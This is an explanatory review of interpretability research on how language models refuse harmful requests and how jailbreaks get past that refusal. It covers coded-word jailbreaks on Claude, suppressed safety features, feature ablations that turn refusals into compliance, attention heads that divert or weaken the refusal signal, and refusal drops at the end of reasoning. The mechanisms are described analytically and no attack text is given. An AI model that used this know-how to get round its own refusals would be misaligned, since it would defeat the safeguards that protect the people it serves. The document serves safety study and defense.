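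Lindsey and colleagues also studied one jailbreak, in which the user hid the dangerous word in a simple code and asked for instructions. Claude decoded the word, began to comply, and then refused at the start of the next sentence. Claude refused immediately when the same request was stated openly.

The graph suggests that Claude didn't refuse while decoding the word because it hadn't yet recognised the danger, rather than because something held the refusal back. Separate groups of features each contributed part of the word to the output, but the model never combined the parts internally. It therefore had no representation of the dangerous subject that could drive a refusal until it had written the complete word.

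This does not explain why Claude continued after writing the word. By then, features for the dangerous subject and for a request for instructions were both active. Two features that might have led to refusal were also active, but only at about 30 and 10 per cent of their highest levels on the open request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the attention heads had not yet joined the subject to the request, so that nothing represented a request for instructions on that subject.

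In a test of this idea, activating a feature for the combined meaning at the decoded word also activated the "harmful request" features and could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating features for the subject alone raised the probability of refusal to 6 per cent at most. This supports the explanation that the "harmful request" features had received too little input, although forcing a feature on could also overcome suppression that the graph did not show.

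The combined meaning appeared once Claude had restated the request in its own words, but the model still finished its sentence before refusing. Features that mark a new sentence seemed to help it switch from complying to refusing. When the researchers switched these features off but kept the attention patterns fixed, Claude refused even more directly, but when they let attention respond to the change, it went on complying. The important step evidently depended on attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed and does not explain.

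Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal and preliminary results, describes a related jailbreak attempt that Claude refused. The prompt spelled out the dangerous word in separate letters, and the researchers had expected it to fall between the open request and the successful code. But the graph contained none of the features specific to making the dangerous object that had driven the other refusals. Claude also refused a harmless version of the request about detecting the object, and its reply wrongly implied that the researchers had asked how to make it.

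The model refused this prompt as expected, but for an unexpected reason. The researchers traced the "harmful request" features back and found mostly error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that their dictionary does not capture. They wondered whether the spelled-out word resembled jailbreaks that the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence.

A more basic limitation is that the attribution graph for the successful coded request doesn't itself explain why the refusal circuit failed to activate. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as a general shortcoming of their method. An attribution graph contains only active features, because inactive ones contribute nothing to the reply. It therefore also omits the connections into inactive features, including those from any features that suppressed them. In the "known answer" case,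 the researchers could look for such connections because they already knew from the unknown name which features to examine. For the coded request, they had to compare the prompt with the open version and guess what was missing.

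## Safety features held down by other features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind attribution graphs and lists the absence of inactive features among its main limitations. Tens of millions of features are inactive, and it is hard to find the few that would have been active if others had not suppressed them. The researchers suggest comparing pairs of prompts and focusing on features that are active on at least one of the two.

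In October 2026, Swain and Dutta published the most direct test so far of whether framings suppress safety features. They hypothesized that a fictional framing, for example, activates story features, which then suppress the safety features that the request would otherwise activate. They studied five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with about one to eight billion parameters, using a transcoder for each layer. The transcoders for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, have about 5.9 million features in total. They ran 86,157 prompts through each model, and another language model labelled each response as benign, a refusal or harmful compliance.

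### Drive, suppression and a combined score

As in attribution graphs, the connection from an active feature s to a later feature t is the dot product of s's decoder vector and t's encoder vector, dₛ · eₜ. If this is negative, s is a suppressor of t. Swain and Dutta use these connections in a score that combines three quantities.

The first is drive, which is supposed to measure how strongly a prompt pushes feature t towards activating:

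drive = eₜ · h̄

Here h̄ is the residual-stream state at the feature's layer, averaged over all tokens of the prompt. Suppression strength adds up the negative influences:

suppression = Σ āₛ |dₛ · eₜ|

The sum covers all active suppressors of t, and āₛ is the average activation of suppressor s over the prompt's tokens. For example, if one suppressor has an average activation of 4 and a connection of −0.5, and another has an average activation of 1 and a connection of −2, the suppression strength is 2 + 2 = 4.

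Safety criticality is the share of refusals that turn into harmful compliance when the researchers ablate the feature. They test this only on refused prompts where the feature is active. The combined score, which they call the Counterfactual Activation Potential, is

CAP = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

where z(x) is the number of standard deviations by which x lies above or below the average for the model's features with non-zero criticality. The researchers chose a product so that a feature would score highly only if all three quantities were high.

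A high score does not guarantee that a feature is both strongly driven and strongly suppressed, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A feature with a criticality of 0.7 scores 1 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 if its drive and suppression are both one standard deviation above average. If both are one standard deviation below average, it scores (−1) × (−1) × 0.7, which is also 0.7. Swain and Dutta list ten top features for each model, and 17 of the 50 have below-average drive and below-average suppression. They point out that the product is positive whether both values are above average or both are below, but still treat a high score as the mark of a suppressed safety feature.

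A more serious problem is that the formula for drive, eₜ · h̄, measures what is left after suppression, because the residual stream already contains what the suppressors wrote. In the earlier invented example, where a framed request had a drive of 5 and a suppression of 3.5, the formula would give a drive of 1.5 instead of 5.

This matters because Swain and Dutta call a feature suppressed when its drive is positive and its suppressors are active. If the suppression in the example were 6 instead of 3.5, the drive would be −1 and the feature would no longer count as suppressed. The definition therefore excludes the most strongly suppressed features. Adding the suppression strength back to the measured drive would give a rough estimate of the original input, but Swain and Dutta do not report it.

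### Ablating 50 candidates in each model

Ablating millions of features one by one would take far too long, so Swain and Dutta first looked for features more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. For each group of prompts, they multiplied a feature's average activation by the number of prompts that activated it, and kept the features for which this product was clearly larger on refused prompts. They then ranked the remaining features by Cohen's d, the gap between the two average activations divided by the usual variation within a group. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the 35,831 features active on at least one prompt to 50 candidates.

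The method considered only features that were active on a minimum number of refused prompts. It can therefore find features that respond to plain requests and weaken when a framing is added, but not features that others suppress on every harmful request. Those suppressed features are also among the 99 per cent that are inactive on a given prompt.

The researchers then set each candidate to zero from the last token of the prompt onwards, while the model wrote its reply. They counted a candidate as validated if this turned at least one refusal into harmful compliance.

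| Model | Type | Candidates validated | Highest share of refusals lost to one ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | base | 94% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | base | 100% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | chat | 78% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | chat | 100% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | chat | 84% | 53.8% |

The column for validated candidates is weak evidence, since a candidate needs to change only one reply in up to 100 attempts. If an arbitrary disturbance turned only 3 per cent of refusals into compliance, it would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of changing at least one reply in 100 attempts. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1 8B with 1,000 ordinary features and found that 817 of them broke at least one refusal. Adding a feature's vector is a different intervention from ablation, but Swain and Dutta report no ablation of random features to show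 the base rate for their method.

The last column is more convincing, because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to remove half or more of a chat model's refusals. A second run of the whole procedure, on HarmBench, found many of the same features. In Gemma-3-4B, 33 of the 39 features that the researchers validated on HarmBench had also passed the first time. One of the features they compared removed 54 per cent of refusals on both sets of prompts, and another removed 49 per cent on the first set and 51 per cent on the second.

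The results for the two base models are harder to interpret. Base models can refuse even without chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post, reports that three base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, judging by typical refusal phrases, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. But Swain and Dutta say that Gemma-2-2B refuses by repeating the prompt or drifting to another subject. In one of their examples, the model answered a harmful request with a grammar exercise, and after ablation it answered with a different one. In another, its reply changed from an unrelated maths problem to a table of phone subscriptions. The researchers chose these examples because the replies before and after ablation differed most. If these examples are typical, many of the changes in this model's replies are not changes from refusal to harmful compliance.

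Even some of the chat model's replies are ambiguous. In the three published excerpts from Qwen3-8B, the replies before ablation are clear refusals. After ablation, two replies continue in the user's voice, listing what the user needs, and the third restates the request in more detail. The researchers cut the excerpts short to avoid printing harmful content, so the full replies may have gone further. Three language models agreed on 94 to 97 per cent of the labels for harmful compliance, but they could all have mislabelled an expanded request as an answer.

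Criticality also varied between runs. The paper gives a maximum of 81.0 per cent for Gemma-2-2B in one place and 85.2 per cent in another, because the second figure comes from an earlier ablation of ten features. One of those ten removed 82.4 per cent of refusals in the earlier run but only 65 per cent in the later one. The feature that scored 85.2 per cent is not in the later run's top ten, the lowest of which scored 65 per cent, so either the researchers did not retest it or its criticality fell by about 20 points. Two other features scored almost the same both times.

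Most of the validated features lie in the last fifth of the layers, and about half of Qwen3-8B's candidates are in the final layer. Arditi and colleagues had excluded this part of the model from their search because a direction there might only represent the first word of a refusal. Because no layer follows the final one, a feature there can only change the probabilities of the next word, and through that word the rest of the reply, much like the feature Kazei found for opening a refusal. In many cases, the ablations may therefore have interrupted the writing of a refusal rather than the recognition of harm.

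### Rewording refused requests

The second experiment tested for suppression under actual framings. For each feature, Swain and Dutta took refused requests on which the feature was highly active and rewrote them with PAIR, an automated method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until the target model complies. The rewritten prompts presented the request as fiction, technical documentation or educational material. Swain and Dutta then compared the feature's activation and suppression strength on the original and rewritten requests. The table summarises the results for ten features in each model.

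| Model | Features that weakened | Weakened with more suppression | Largest fall in activation | Suppression of that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 8 | 80% | 4.0 times as strong |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 60% | 3.2 times as strong |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 5 | 33% | 2.3 times as strong |
| Gemma-2-2B (base) | 3 | 3 | 86% | 4.2 times as strong |

In the three chat models, suppression and activation moved in opposite directions for 27 of the 30 features. Nineteen weakened as their suppression rose, and eight became more active as it fell. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which an average fall in activation could not have shown. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature whose ablation removed the most refusals became 16 per cent more active on the reworded prompts. A feature can therefore be necessary for refusing plain requests even if rewording them does not weaken it.

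Base Gemma-2-2B did not follow the pattern. Suppression strength rose for all ten features, by a factor of 3.2 to 6.6, but only three weakened. Swain and Dutta explain that some features are active mainly while the model writes, and that others respond to the longer, more structured text of a rewritten prompt. Neither explanation fits one feature, whose average activation was 90.5 on both the plain and the reworded requests, even though its suppression strength was 4.7 times as large on the reworded ones.

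One reason may be that the measure counts only negative influences. Suppose a plain request gives a feature positive input of 10 and negative input of 2, for a total of 8. A longer prompt activates more features of every kind and raises these inputs to 18 and 8. Suppression has quadrupled, but the total has risen to 10. To know whether suppression explains a change in activation, the researchers would also have to report the change in positive input. They argue that if activation falls while suppression stays constant, positive input must have fallen. But a rise in suppression does not show that positive input stayed the same, because both can change at once.

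Averaging over tokens could also produce the reported pattern, even if nothing suppresses the safety feature at the tokens where it is active. Suppose a request has ten tokens, and a safety feature has an activation of 30 at two of them and zero at the rest, for an average of 6. A suppressor has an activation of 1 at all ten. A framing then adds 40 tokens of story after the request, and at each of these the safety feature has an activation of zero and the suppressor has an activation of 5. Neither feature's activations change at the original ten tokens, but the safety feature's average falls by 80 per cent, to 60 / 50 = 1.2, and the suppressor's average rises from 1 to (10 + 200) / 50 = 4.2. These changes are almost the same as the largest ones in the chat models.

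Averaging can't explain all the results, because actual rewordings also change the request's own tokens, and ten of the 30 features in the chat models became more active. Comparing the features at matching tokens, or at the assistant-start tokens as Chowdhury and colleagues did, would show how much averaging explains.

The choice of requests also exaggerates the falls, through regression to the mean. If a feature's activation averages 30 across refused prompts and the researchers pick prompts where it averages 50, part of the excess probably comes from incidental details of wording. A rewrite replaces those details, so even one with no particular effect on the feature would tend to bring its activation back towards 30, a fall of up to 40 per cent.

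Rewritten prompts that the model still refused would have been a good control for both problems, because they are also longer than the original and replace its incidental details. The researchers had many such prompts, since only 182 of their 503 attempts on Gemma-2-2B succeeded, but they report nothing about suppression in the other 321. If suppression rose just as much in those failures, it would not explain why the successful prompts worked. Yeo and colleagues found that the activation of refusal features weakened far more in successful attacks than in failed ones, but nobody has made the same comparison for suppression.

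The claim that framings mainly suppress the highest-scoring features is stronger than the results support. The published comparison omits the four highest-scoring features in Gemma-3-4B and the second, third and fourth in Qwen3-1.7B. An appendix states that Gemma-3-4B's top feature is among those that lose the most activation, but gives no measurement for it. The three highest-scoring features that the researchers did test in that model all have below-average drive and below-average suppression on plain requests, so their high scores come from multiplying two negative values. Because their suppression starts low, it can also show a large relative rise more easily. An increase of 0.5 doubles suppression that starts at 0.5 but raises suppression that starts at 5 by only a tenth.

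### Strengthening suppressors on an unchanged prompt

The third experiment avoids the problems of rewording by leaving the requests unchanged. Swain and Dutta took requests that a model refused and multiplied the activations of all of a safety feature's suppressors while the model ran. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen active features from the same layers.

| Intervention | Average change in the safety feature's activation | Refusals that became harmful compliance |
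|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features multiplied by 8 | −6% | 5% |

This is the best evidence in the study for the inhibitory explanation. Stronger suppressors weakened the safety feature and removed more refusals at every step, while random features had a much smaller effect. Features with negative connections to a safety feature can evidently reduce refusal without a change to the prompt.

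The experiment does not show that the suppressors reduce refusal by weakening that particular safety feature. A suppressor adds a vector that many later features read. If the suppressor represents storytelling, making it eight times as strong might push the model to continue a story even if the safety feature were unchanged. The researchers do not report a test in which they strengthen the suppressors while holding the safety feature at its normal activation. If the model refused again in that test, the effect would have to pass through the feature.

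The figures also don't match the simple sum that defines suppression. Doubling the suppressors adds their original contribution once more and lowers the feature's activation by 24 per cent. Multiplying them by four adds it three times, so the activation should fall by 72 per cent, and multiplying them by eight should switch the feature off. The measured falls were 35 and 42 per cent respectively. One possible reason is that some features dropped to zero at the first step and could fall no further, while others barely responded. Another is that models rescale the residual stream before each block uses it, which limits the effect of greatly enlarging one part of it. Either way, the connections that Swain and Dutta calculate from the weights predict the direction of the effect better than its size.

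Their calculation has known weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues found that connections computed directly from weights include many that never affect the model because the two features are never active together, a problem they call interference. The usual remedy is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but this would remove the strongest suppressors, since a feature that always prevents another from activating is never active with it. The calculation also leaves out influences that attention heads carry between tokens. A story before a request could weaken a safety feature at the request through these heads, and the suppression measure would not include that effect.

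For the features that weakened most, the framings increased suppression by a factor of about two to four. When the researchers increased suppression twofold and fourfold without changing the prompts, only 9 and 18 per cent of refusals disappeared. The successful rewordings removed all refusals because the researchers kept only those that worked. Suppressing one safety feature is therefore unlikely to explain most of a framing's effect, but it could be one of many similar effects, since a framing may suppress dozens of safety features at once.

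### Undoing the suppression

If suppression caused the refusals to disappear, removing it should bring them back. Swain and Dutta tried this on reworded prompts that the model was answering. Weakening a feature's suppressors raised the feature's activation but did not reliably restore the refusal. They also reset single features in Gemma-2-2B to their activation on the original request, which restored refusal in 27 of 182 cases (14.8 per cent).

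The researchers conclude that refusal depends on several features together. Suppose a model refuses only when three features are all active. Ablating any one of them stops the refusal. A framing that suppresses all three also stops it, and restoring one doesn't bring the refusal back because the other two are still inactive. This would explain why removing a single feature had a large effect and restoring one had a small effect.

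However, the 14.8 per cent figure comes mostly from features that had not weakened on the reworded prompts. The table groups the ten features by how their average activation changed on those prompts.

| Change on reworded prompts | Number of features | Refusals restored, by feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 3 | 10–25% |
| Unchanged | 2 | 0–10% |
| More active | 5 | 5.6–30% |

The five features in the bottom row were more active on the reworded prompts, so restoring their original activation meant turning them down. One of them, which was about 19 times as active on the reworded prompts as on the originals, produced the highest rate of restored refusals in the experiment, 30 per cent. Releasing a suppressed feature cannot explain these refusals. Only the three features that had weakened could have been suppressed. Restoring them brought back refusal in 10, 20 and 25 per cent of cases, in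 a base model whose refusals are hard to identify.

A low success rate would not prove that refusal is distributed, either. In the earlier invented example, a framing could also stop the refusal by breaking the link between a safety feature and later layers. Restoring the feature's activation would then fail even if no other feature mattered. It would also fail if the framing worked mainly by reducing attention to the request. These explanations predict different results when researchers restore many features at once, which Swain and Dutta did not try.

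Their account, in which every feature is necessary, implies that ablating any one should stop the refusal. This is also in tension with Prakash and colleagues' finding that dormant features take over when active ones are ablated, which implies that ablating one should rarely matter. Prakash and colleagues ablated whole sets of features in a Gemma 2 model of the same size and obtained harmful answers to only 33 per cent of prompts, while Swain and Dutta report up to 81 per cent from ablating a single feature. The difference may arise because the studies used different kinds of dictionary and Swain and Dutta tested each feature only on prompts that activated it. The base model's unusual refusals may also contribute.

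A mixture of the two arrangements is possible. In the earlier run on Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature that responded to requests for confidential information removed 85.2 per cent of the refusals it was tested on, while ablating the one covering the widest range of harms removed 49 per cent. Swain and Dutta think specialised features have no substitutes, whereas several features share the function of a broad one. The feature descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them after reading replies from before and after each ablation.

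They also suggest that better-trained models spread refusal over more features, because ablating the most critical feature in Qwen3-8B removed only 53.8 per cent of refusals. But they compare Qwen3-8B with Gemma-2-2B, a base model, and the highest figure in the main comparison of the five models comes from Gemma-3-4B, a chat-trained model. The ablations in the three chat models support the view that many individual features contribute to refusal, but they do not show that the features act independently of a common direction, since any number of features could contribute to one.

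### Comparison with the refusal direction

Swain and Dutta argue that a single direction describes refusal poorly, because it can't predict which prompts a model will refuse. They tested how well several measures separate benign prompts from refused harmful ones. Each score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt ranks above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

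| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on the refusal direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| Activations of all recorded features | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| Drive, suppression and criticality of the 50 candidates | 0.788 | 0.719 |

The comparison favours the researchers' method, shown in the bottom row, because it uses a classifier they trained on 150 numbers, three for each candidate feature, while the refusal direction gives one number per prompt with no further training. One of the three numbers, criticality, is the same for a given feature on every prompt, so it contributed nothing to the classifier. Removing those 50 numbers left the scores unchanged in the models they checked.

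The classifier's advantage does seem real, since it scored 0.657 in Gemma-2-2B when given only the activations of the same 50 candidates. Activation is zero whenever a feature is below its threshold, but drive still shows how close the feature came to activating. Inactive features can therefore carry useful information about a prompt, but this doesn't show that other features suppressed them. Drive is a projection of the residual stream on a feature's encoder vector, so the classifier is in effect reading the stream along 50 directions instead of one. It also gave drive considerably more weight than suppression. The researchers do not report how well drive performs by itself, which would show whether suppression adds anything.

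A direction can control refusal even if it classifies prompts poorly. Arditi and colleagues selected theirs by what happened when they removed or added it. The score of 0.453 is more surprising, because refused prompts in Qwen3-8B projected slightly less on the direction than benign ones did. The classifier trained on all recorded activations did even worse in that model. The prompts or the token position may have made the separation unusually hard, since other studies find clear differences between plain harmful and harmless requests.

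The highest-scoring features in Qwen3-8B write vectors that point away from the refusal direction and towards the average state on successful jailbreaks. Swain and Dutta take this as an advantage of their score, because a search for features aligned with refusal would have missed most of them. But removing features that write against refusal should make the model more likely to refuse, and ablating these made it comply. A feature in an earlier layer could promote refusal indirectly by activating later ones, but most of these are in the final layer. They might instead support particular words that appear in both refusals and harmful answers, such as the names of crimes. The correlation is based on only ten features, so it may not hold for the rest.

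### One suppressor or many

The results make it plausible that framings weaken refusal through inhibition, but do not measure how much inhibition contributes. Strengthening suppressors can remove refusals, and in the chat models suppression rises on most of the features that weaken. The experiments have not shown that the refusals disappeared because of this rise, rather than because the framing also reduced the positive input or the attention to the request. *HARC* gives a different account of automatically reworded requests, and no independent group seems to have replicated the experiments yet.

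Hoffend (2025) made a loosely related observation while tracking a harm signal through the layers of Llama-3.1 70B. Between its peak and the output, the signal fell by 6 to 13 per cent on plain harmful prompts and by 51 per cent on jailbreaks, including role-play. Later layers may be suppressing the signal, but they may also be failing to renew it, and Hoffend acknowledges that the pattern has other explanations. The result comes from a forum post and covers only one model.

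The experiments also do not show whether a framing works through one suppressing feature or many. The suppression measure adds up all suppressors of a safety feature, and the researchers strengthened or weakened them only as a group. A fourfold increase in the total could come from one story feature becoming very active or from hundreds of features each contributing a little. Swain and Dutta illustrate their hypothesis with story features, but they do not identify which suppressors became more active under fiction, technical documentation or educational framings. If the largest contributors were features for long or formally structured text, similar suppression might appear in long, harmless requests.

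## Attention heads that pass on or weaken the refusal signal

The connections that Swain and Dutta calculated do not include the effects of attention heads. Only attention heads can carry information about harm from the request to the position where the reply begins, so a framing that interferes with them could prevent a refusal without suppressing any safety feature at the request's tokens.

Early experiments on Llama-2 7B showed that a few heads can make the model refuse a harmless request. Researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests for instructions, which differed only in the object to be made. They ran the model on a harmless request and replaced some of its activations with those from a harmful one. To measure refusal, they subtracted the model's score for "Sure" as the next word from its score for "Sorry". Replacing the outputs of six heads at a single token position moved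 the model towards refusing harmless requests, and doubling those outputs made it refuse explicitly. For example, it declined to explain how to make a pie, while still correctly describing the request as one about a pie.

Weakening the same heads on harmful requests did not stop the model from refusing, so the six heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. However, the researchers could suppress refusal by averaging what the heads wrote into a single direction and subtracting it from the residual stream. As in the earlier example of ten features, this is probably because other components write along the same direction.

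### Two ways for a head to lose the signal

A head at the end of the prompt gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

If vᵢ is the vector that the head would copy from token i, its contribution along the refusal direction r̂ is

Σ αᵢ (vᵢ · r̂)

Suppose that vᵢ · r̂ is 4 for the harmful words and 0 for everything else. With half its attention on the harmful words, the head contributes 2 along r̂. A story around the request could lower this to 0.4 by reducing the harmful words' share of attention to a tenth. The contribution would also fall to 0.4 if the harmful words kept their half and the other half went to a story whose vᵢ · r̂ is −3.2, since 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The head's output along r̂ is the same in both cases, although the first change weakens the signal to refuse and the second adds a signal against refusing.

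Added text also reduces the attention on the request because each head's attention weights sum to 1. Researchers who measure attention have to separate this dilution from any effect of the text's content.

### Attention that moves away from the request

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the first kind of change in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added up the attention from the prompt's last token to the harmful request, and divided it by the same sum for the request alone. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads was about 0.8 when they appended a 60-token suffix, before optimising it, and had fallen to about 0.3 by the end of the search for an effective suffix. The suffix stayed the same length, so dilution explains at most the initial drop from 1 to 0.8, and the rest must come from the choice of tokens. This agrees with the diverted attention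 that Arditi and colleagues found in a few heads of Qwen 1.8B.

The evidence is weaker for attacks that use meaningful text, such as a template around the request or a long series of example conversations before it. Hu and colleagues replaced part of this text with the letter "x", then restored the original words in stages. As they restored more words, the attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell. But meaningful words probably attract more attention than a row of x's in any prompt, harmful or not. The attention ratio also covers every head in the model, most of which have no known role in refusal.

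Hu and colleagues built a defence on their finding that divides the attention scores by a number T below 1 before computing the weights, which makes large weights larger. With T = 0.5, two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. The defence resisted attacks about as well as one existing method and better than another. These results don't establish that it works by returning attention to the request. If the framing has already reduced the request's weight to 0.3, the same operation lowers it to 0.16. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that attention may concentrate on the surrounding text instead, and suggest that the attack then fails because the model misses the harmful request.

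Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found signs of the second kind of change, suppression. They compared requests that Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B refused with successful attack versions of the same requests. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

Some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed much less to refusal under attack than on the plain requests. When the researchers broke these contributions down by token, the attack text contributed negatively, as the story did in the second case above. Weakening a few of these heads was enough to make the models comply with nearly all of a set of requests they normally refused. Yin, Han and Li point out that real attacks may cause compliance in other ways.

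Heads in the middle layers, by contrast, remained active during successful attacks, and some responded more strongly to the attack text than to the plain request. Ablating these heads substantially weakened the refusal direction in those layers. A framing can evidently succeed even when it reduces only some of the inputs to refusal.

The scores for early heads are less certain than those for later ones. The researchers calculated the early scores by tracing the refusal direction backwards from the middle layers through the heads' weights, treating the model as linear and leaving out the feed-forward blocks. A head that weakens the refusal signal in this calculation may have a different effect in the full model.

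### A gate and its amplifiers

Heads also depend on one another. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the heads that connect detecting sensitive content to refusing in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. He used 120 sensitive prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one. He tested refusals in Phi with harmful requests, but his detailed analysis of Qwen concerns Chinese political censorship, so it may not apply to harmful requests.

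Frank took the ordinary answer that a model gives to the harmless prompt and measured how improbable this answer becomes after the sensitive one. If L is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over its tokens, the gap is

L(after the sensitive prompt) − L(after the harmless prompt)

A head's necessity is the share of this gap that closes when its output on the harmless prompt replaces its output on the sensitive one. Its sufficiency is the share that appears after the opposite replacement. For example, if L is 5 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the harmless one, the gap is 4. If replacing the head's output lowers L from 5 to 4.8, its necessity is 0.2 / 4, or 5 per cent.

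In each model, one head in an intermediate layer stood out among those Frank tested. He calls it a gate because later heads amplify the signal and partly depend on the gate. The last column gives the number of later heads whose direct contribution to refusal fell when he removed the gate.

| Model | Necessity of the gate | Sufficiency of the gate | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
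| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The percentages are small but not accidental. For Qwen, none of 10,000 randomised versions of the comparison produced an effect as large. The heads' attention patterns also fit Frank's description. The gate in Qwen attends mostly to the sensitive word, whereas the amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they presumably strengthen a signal that is already there. But removing the gate only partly weakened the amplifiers, so they also receive the signal in other ways. Frank tested replacements for only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so he may have missed others that matter as much.

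As expected for such a weak gate, it had little effect on what the model wrote. Frank tested this in Phi by disabling different groups of heads and having people label the replies without telling them which group he had disabled.

| Heads disabled in Phi-4-mini | Refusals among 33 replies |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 |
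| Ten heads in several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads in several layers | 14 |

The differences among the first four rows could be chance. Disabling attention heads clearly reduced refusal only when the group spanned several layers. This did not hold for Gemma, where disabling a large group reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 replies to 29. The labels don't show how many of the replies that weren't refusals were harmful.

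Inserting the gate's output into a harmless prompt has little effect, as with the three heads that Chowdhury and colleagues studied under role-play. Replacing those three heads, however, had a much larger effect on the replies. Frank also compared smaller and larger models from four families, and in every pair the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model. If this trend holds, searching for one decisive head will become less useful as models grow. When Frank encoded prompts in a cipher, the gate lost most of its influence, perhaps because the model had not yet decoded the text at that layer.

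### Refusals that disappear as reasoning ends

In a reasoning model, heads have to carry the signal across a long chain of thought as well. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed it with a classifier that reads the internal state h at any token and estimates the probability of a refusal:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector w and the number b come from training on examples. In several models with weak safety training, this refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Before the drop, it was about as high as in related models with better safety training. Models that did well in safety tests showed little or no drop.

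The refusal signal drops at a fixed sequence of tokens that closes the reasoning. The same tokens appear with harmless requests, where the researchers saw no such drop, so the tokens alone can't cause it. Attention heads at these positions must bring in information from the earlier text.

The high score may partly reflect the harmfulness of the request, not just how close the model was to refusing. Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on 256 examples, using refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers from a general chat collection, so harm and refusal always occurred together. The model may have represented the request as harmful throughout its reasoning without ever being close to refusing.

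To find the heads responsible, the researchers applied the classifier's weights to each head's individual output at the point of the drop. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, made strongly negative contributions, meaning they weakened the refusal signal. Ablating the 3 per cent of heads with the most negative contributions lowered the attack success rate, the share of replies that another model judged harmful, to below 10 per cent. When the researchers ablated 10 per cent of heads, the refusal score more than doubled.

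The return of refusal after attention heads are removed can distinguish suppression from weak support, because removing a head that merely failed to support refusal would not restore it. A fall in activation cannot distinguish the two. However, the test also counts a garbled reply as harmless. The researchers rescaled the remaining signal to keep the text coherent, and they did not generate replies with 10 per cent of the heads removed because the text might have broken down. They also warn that the heads may serve other tasks and that models can compensate for missing parts.

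The heads could weaken refusal as a by-product of helping the model start its answer. Once a chain of thought has worked towards an answer, the next step is probably to give it, and any head that helps with this step makes the words of a refusal less likely. This explanation fits another result: when the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced the model to reply, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

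Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose training examples. For each example, they calculated a misalignment score

M = I − I′

where I is the refusal score during the reasoning and I′ is the score at the end. They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the 700 examples with the highest M from a collection of about 40,000.

| Training data | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
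|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All, about 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The figures are attack success rates on plain harmful requests (JailbreakBench) and adversarial ones (WildJailbreak). The paper's abstract gives the selected share of the data as 1.7 per cent, while its introduction gives 1.3 per cent. The abstract's figure is right, since 700 of 40,000 is 1.75 per cent. The introduction also reports attack success rates below 5 per cent, but only one of the four results is that low.

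Still, training on 700 examples achieved most of what training on the full collection did. So little training would probably not have been enough if the models had not represented harm at all. It is harder to judge how much the selection of those examples mattered, because the smallest alternative the researchers compared them with had 5,616. Seven hundred examples picked at random might have worked nearly as well.

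### Heads carry the information, feed-forward blocks write the refusal

All the studies so far looked mainly at heads. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared them with feed-forward blocks in 18 pairs of models, each with a base version and a chat version, from one to 27 billion parameters. They read off how strongly the state h favours words that open a refusal over words that open an answer:

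R(h) = log Σ exp(z) over refusal words − log Σ exp(z) over compliance words

where z is the score that the state would give each word if the model stopped at that layer. The change in R across a block measures how much refusal the block writes. To isolate the response to harm, they subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

In all 18 chat models, the feed-forward blocks wrote more of this harm-specific refusal than the attention heads did. Training moved the feed-forward blocks' positive contribution towards the end of the model, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23 per cent of it in the base versions and 64 per cent in the chat versions. The heads' outputs distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than the feed-forward blocks' outputs did, especially in early layers, and this was already true before chat training.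 Training therefore seems to have changed how the models use information about harm more than whether they have it.

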